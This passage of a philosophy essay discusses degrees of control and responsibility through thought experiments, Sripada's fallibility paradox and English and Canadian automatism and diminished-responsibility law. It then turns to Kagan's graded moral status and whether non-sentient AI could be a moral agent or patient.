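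We can also compare Thomas and Marcia by counting the situations in which each would go to the airport. Suppose we list 100 situations much like that afternoon, in all of which they have good reason to go. In some it is raining, and in others you have a broken ankle or have called to remind them. If Thomas would go in 80 and Marcia in 10, he had much more control over whether he kept his promise than she had over whether she kept hers.

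Coates and Swenson consider only the nearest situation in which a person responds, so their measure can give a different result from counting situations. Suppose Marcia would get up if her sister rang, but for almost nothing else. A phone call is a small change, so on their measure she is nearly as responsible as Thomas, although she would still let you down in most of the 100 situations. Counting seems fairer here, but someone has to choose the situations, as with Shepherd's success rates.

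Neither method deals well with selfishness. Imagine a third friend, Victor, who is healthy but so fond of comfort that only a fire would make him move. He responds as rarely as Marcia does, and only to changes as large, but most people would blame him more. Coates and Swenson discuss a similar objection about bigots, who may not see that they have moral reasons to treat everyone equally. They answer that people's present receptivity is only one factor in how responsible they are. One could also consider a person's part in becoming selfish, but Victor may always have been that way.

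Coates and Swenson's account better explains how age affects responsibility. Alexandra, 14, and Davis, 37, have each robbed a convenience store. Both would have walked away if they had noticed the security cameras, so they react equally well to that reason. Coates and Swenson argue that Alexandra is less responsible because she is less receptive to reasons. A normal 14-year-old doesn't yet appreciate the full range of moral reasons or weigh them as consistently as an adult does.

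Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, also holds that an action is free to the extent that the agent was sensitive to reasons in performing it. But he looks for this sensitivity in what caused the action, rather than in what the agent would have done in other situations. The causes can include absences. Thomas stayed at home partly because he wanted to see the film and partly because nobody gave him a stronger reason to leave. Marcia's depression helps explain why she stayed at home. The absence of stronger reasons to leave doesn't, because she would have stayed even if most such reasons had been present. When two people push a car, both cause it to move, but one may contribute more. Similarly, an action is free to the extent that reasons, and the absence of opposing reasons, contributed to it.

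This gives a better verdict on Victor, who stayed put because he preferred to and nothing he cared about outweighed that. It also explains why a bystander who would have intervened, but didn't, makes no difference to blame. Coates and Swenson get the same result by ignoring whatever is causally isolated from the action. But nobody knows how to tell whether depression contributed 30% or 70% to Marcia's afternoon on the couch, and the best evidence would probably be how often she gets up on other afternoons. Counting may therefore still be useful as evidence of responsibility, even if it isn't what responsibility consists in.

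### Blame for the thousandth trial

A very reliable person raises a different problem. In *The Fallibility Paradox*, Sripada objects to theories like Fischer and Ravizza's using the woman who made four errors in 1,000 trials of the Stroop task. Fei, as he calls her, is deeply committed to doing well, and the process that produces her answers is highly responsive to reasons on every trial, including the four she gets wrong. The theories therefore seem to imply that she is responsible for those errors, although no human could avoid making a few. The errors become a moral matter if each one costs a charity $100.

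The paradox gets worse if responsibility comes in degrees. Suppose it rises with the share of situations in which a person would have done the right thing. Fei scores 0.996, while a careless colleague who gets only 80% of the trials right scores 0.8. Fei is then more responsible for each of her errors than he is for each of his, although he should be the more responsible one.

One reply is that a different mechanism was at work on the trials she got wrong. Perhaps the habit of reading took over from her effort to name the ink, and that habit doesn't respond to reasons. Sripada rejects this reply. It risks excusing too much, because something always goes differently when a person fails. Thomas, for example, could say that his laziness was a separate mechanism from his deliberation.

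Another reply is that Fei could have avoided any particular error, even though she couldn't have avoided making some error. That is true, but it shows only that she can't plead inability, and she may have a different excuse.

Defenders of reasons-responsiveness can also accept the conclusion, since people do seem responsible for some lapses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example by Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas. Randy promises to buy bourbon on his way to work, but he starts thinking about a paper he is writing and drives past the shop. He never decided to break his promise, but it seems right for him to apologise, and Murray and Vargas argue that he had the necessary control. The encyclopedia explains how he could have had it. The mind continually ranks what it could attend to by expected value, given the person's aims, and learns to rank better. This process responds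 to reasons, even though it ranked the paper above the bourbon at the wrong moment.

Randy, however, could have put a note on the dashboard, and his failure to do so may show how much the promise mattered to him. Fei had already done everything she could. If that is why we judge them differently, more matters than how reliably a person responds to reasons.

Storrs-Fox (2025), in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, describes two women, Adelle and Amelie, who each have a seizure. Each is still able to avoid hitting a man named Ed with a crowbar, but the seizure makes that ability very slightly fallible. Adelle's seizure makes her hit Ed. Amelie's doesn't, but she hits him because she wants to. Their abilities were equally fallible, but only Amelie is to blame. Storrs-Fox explains the difference by saying that Adelle was "impelled", which he takes to mean that what she did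 doesn't manifest anything she cares about.

Fei's errors don't manifest anything she cares about either, so she is excused for the same reason. Kaiserman could also excuse her, since neural noise contributed much more to Fei's errors than reasons did. Both explanations fit the idea that control makes a person eligible for blame, but that blame for a particular act also depends on what produced the act. Above the minimum, more control doesn't bring more blame by itself, though the two will often go together because more control rules out excuses such as Marcia's.

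### How courts turn degrees into verdicts

A jury has to convict or acquit, so the law has to set thresholds of control, and one of them is close to zero. Early one morning in 1987, a Canadian named Kenneth Parks drove about 23 kilometres to his parents-in-law's home, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. He then drove to a police station and said he thought he had killed someone. Several medical experts testified that he had been sleepwalking throughout. The jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal in *R v Parks* (1992). His defence was automatism, which is a complete defence because a person whose body moves without voluntary control has not, in law, acted.

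Parks must have followed the bends in the road, so measured by a simple success rate, he had a lot of control over the car. The acquittal makes sense only if that control wasn't his, like the purposeful movements of an anarchic hand. An English court might have reached a different verdict on the same evidence. In *R v Burgess* (1991), the Court of Appeal treated violent sleepwalking as a form of insanity. This leads to a special verdict that allows a judge to order treatment instead of releasing the defendant.

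In England, a partial loss of control isn't enough for the defence of automatism. In 1993 the Court of Appeal considered the case of a lorry driver who had drifted along the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. An expert said that the monotony of the road had put the driver into a state of "driving without awareness", in which he could still steer. The court held that the defence requires a total destruction of voluntary control.

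Someone who kills with badly impaired control may have the partial defence of diminished responsibility, which reduces murder to manslaughter. In the seventeenth century, the English judge Matthew Hale recognised that insanity could be partial but did not think partial insanity was an excuse, while George Mackenzie argued in Scotland that punishment should be reduced in proportion to the impairment. Scottish courts developed a partial defence in the nineteenth century, and England adopted one in 1957. Under present English law, an abnormality of mental functioning that arises from a recognised medical condition must have "substantially impaired" the defendant's ability to understand what he was doing, form a rational judgement or exercise self-control. The abnormality must also help explain the killing.

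The word "substantially" sets a threshold without specifying how much impairment meets it. In *R v Golds* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that an impairment can be more than trivial and still not be substantial, and left juries to judge whether it is serious enough. Two killers with almost the same impairment can therefore be convicted of different offences, one of murder and the other of manslaughter. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence, while the judge has a choice of sentence for manslaughter. English sentencing guidelines for manslaughter of this kind grade the sentence by how much responsibility the offender retained. The starting point is 24 years in prison for a high level, 15 years for a medium level and 7 years for a lower one.

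The defence applies only to murder. A man whose depression substantially impaired his self-control when he broke someone's jaw is guilty of the same offence as anyone else, and his condition can affect only his sentence. This restriction is hard to justify as a view about responsibility, since his control was just as impaired as if he had killed someone. It makes more sense if the defence is a way to avoid the mandatory life sentence for murder, which prevents a judge from considering how impaired the defendant's control was.

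### Do more developed agents count for more?

Responsibility concerns what we can expect of an agent, and moral status concerns what others owe it. An agent can have moral status without being responsible for what it does. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear acts purposefully but isn't to blame, because it has no moral duties. It is still a moral patient, meaning a being that others can wrong, and it would be wrong to torture it.

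Many philosophers who write about animals hold that equal interests count equally, whoever has them. On this view, a person's death may be worse than a mouse's because the person loses more, but a given amount of pain matters equally in both. Shelly Kagan disagrees, arguing in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019) that moral status itself comes in degrees and depends on how developed a being's psychological capacities are. These include complex thought, self-awareness, and the kind of agency involved in making plans and having preferences about how one's life should go.

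One of Kagan's main arguments concerns fairness. Suppose a normal human life contains 100 units of welfare and a contented mouse's life contains 5. Chronic pain has reduced one woman's life to 60. If we should give priority to whoever is worse off, and everyone has the same status, we should help the mouse before the woman. Kagan thinks this is absurd and argues that we have to adjust welfare for status. If the mouse has a twentieth of the woman's status, we can divide its 5 units by 1/20 to get 100. The woman, at 60, is then worse off, so she comes first.

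The argument depends on the principle that the worse off have priority. Someone who cares only about doing the most good can reject that principle and avoid the problem. Someone who accepts it can compare each creature's life with how well a life of that kind could go. The mouse then has all the welfare it could have and the woman has 60% of hers, so she gets priority without having a higher status. Kagan's conclusion may still be right, but this example doesn't establish it.

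Even if Kagan's view is right, having more control, in the sense of succeeding more often, wouldn't raise anyone's moral status. A professional darts player doesn't have a higher moral status than an amateur. The capacities Kagan has in mind are those that the blinking patient keeps.

Egalitarians object that some human beings don't have those capacities. A person with a very severe cognitive impairment may be no better at planning or reflecting than a dog, so on this view her interests would seem to count for no more than the dog's. Kagan answers that what a being could have been also matters. The impaired woman could have been a person in the full sense, perhaps if an accident at birth hadn't happened, whereas the dog could not. He thinks this gives her a higher status than the dog, though a lower one than a person whose capacities developed normally.

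This is unlikely to satisfy an egalitarian, who wants her to have equal status. It is also unclear why an unrealised possibility should raise status. A woman who would have become a doctor but for an accident has suffered a loss, but that does not entitle her to write prescriptions. And if "could have been" includes remote possibilities, a dog might qualify because its brain could have been radically different. Kagan therefore needs a measure of how remote a possibility is, much as Coates and Swenson do.

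Capacities also vary among ordinary adults, so basing status on them could give a good planner higher status than a poor one. Kagan avoids this by arguing that workable moral rules can include only a few broad levels of status, because we can't measure individual capacities finely enough, and that ordinary adults all fall on the same level. John Rawls had proposed a simpler structure in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that everyone above a minimum capacity for moral personality is owed equal justice, just as every point inside a circle is equally inside it. Rawls treats equality above this threshold as a matter of principle, while Kagan bases equality among ordinary adults partly on the limits of what we can measure. A threshold alone doesn't settle what we owe to those below it.

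### Could something that feels nothing matter?

On a rival view, a being has moral status because it is conscious, or more specifically because it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad. A newborn baby controls very little and plans nothing, but it can be in pain, and that is enough to make hurting it wrong. The same goes for someone so paralysed that she can't move her eyes. On this view, a greater capacity to act can change what is good or bad for a being. Imprisonment, for instance, may be worse for someone with plans. But that capacity doesn't make the being's interests count for more.

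Formosa and colleagues hold that a being must be conscious to be a moral patient. They deny that present AI systems are genuine agents, but think that a future system without consciousness might achieve a limited form of moral agency. Unlike a bear, such a system could have duties to others, but nobody could wrong it.

Kagan thinks that agency can be enough for moral standing even without sentience. On his view, it would be wrong to smash a robot for fun if it had long-term projects, revised them as it learned, and preferred to go on existing so that it could finish them, even if it felt nothing. Dung raises the related question of whether agency can contribute to the moral status of non-human beings. His account of agency assumes that a being can act for reasons without being conscious, though he calls this an open question. If acting for reasons does require consciousness, then a robot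 that felt nothing couldn't be an agent of the most developed kind, and Kagan's view would disagree in fewer cases with the view that moral standing requires sentience.

The disagreement is about whether anything can be good or bad for a being that feels nothing. People's aims seem to matter beyond their effects on experience, which supports Kagan's view. If a dying man asks his daughter to publish his poems and she burns them after the funeral, she seems to wrong him, although he will never feel it. But he was conscious when he came to care about the poems, and the robot never has been, so the example doesn't show that a being that has never felt anything can be wronged.

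Kagan's view also needs a threshold. If having goals were enough, and Dennett is right that a system has goals whenever it is useful to treat it as having them, then a thermostat would have moral status. Requiring projects and preferences about the future excludes the thermostat, but a defender has to explain why those capacities matter morally when simpler goals don't. The usual explanation is that a being with projects cares how things turn out, but it is hard to say what caring means in a being without feelings.
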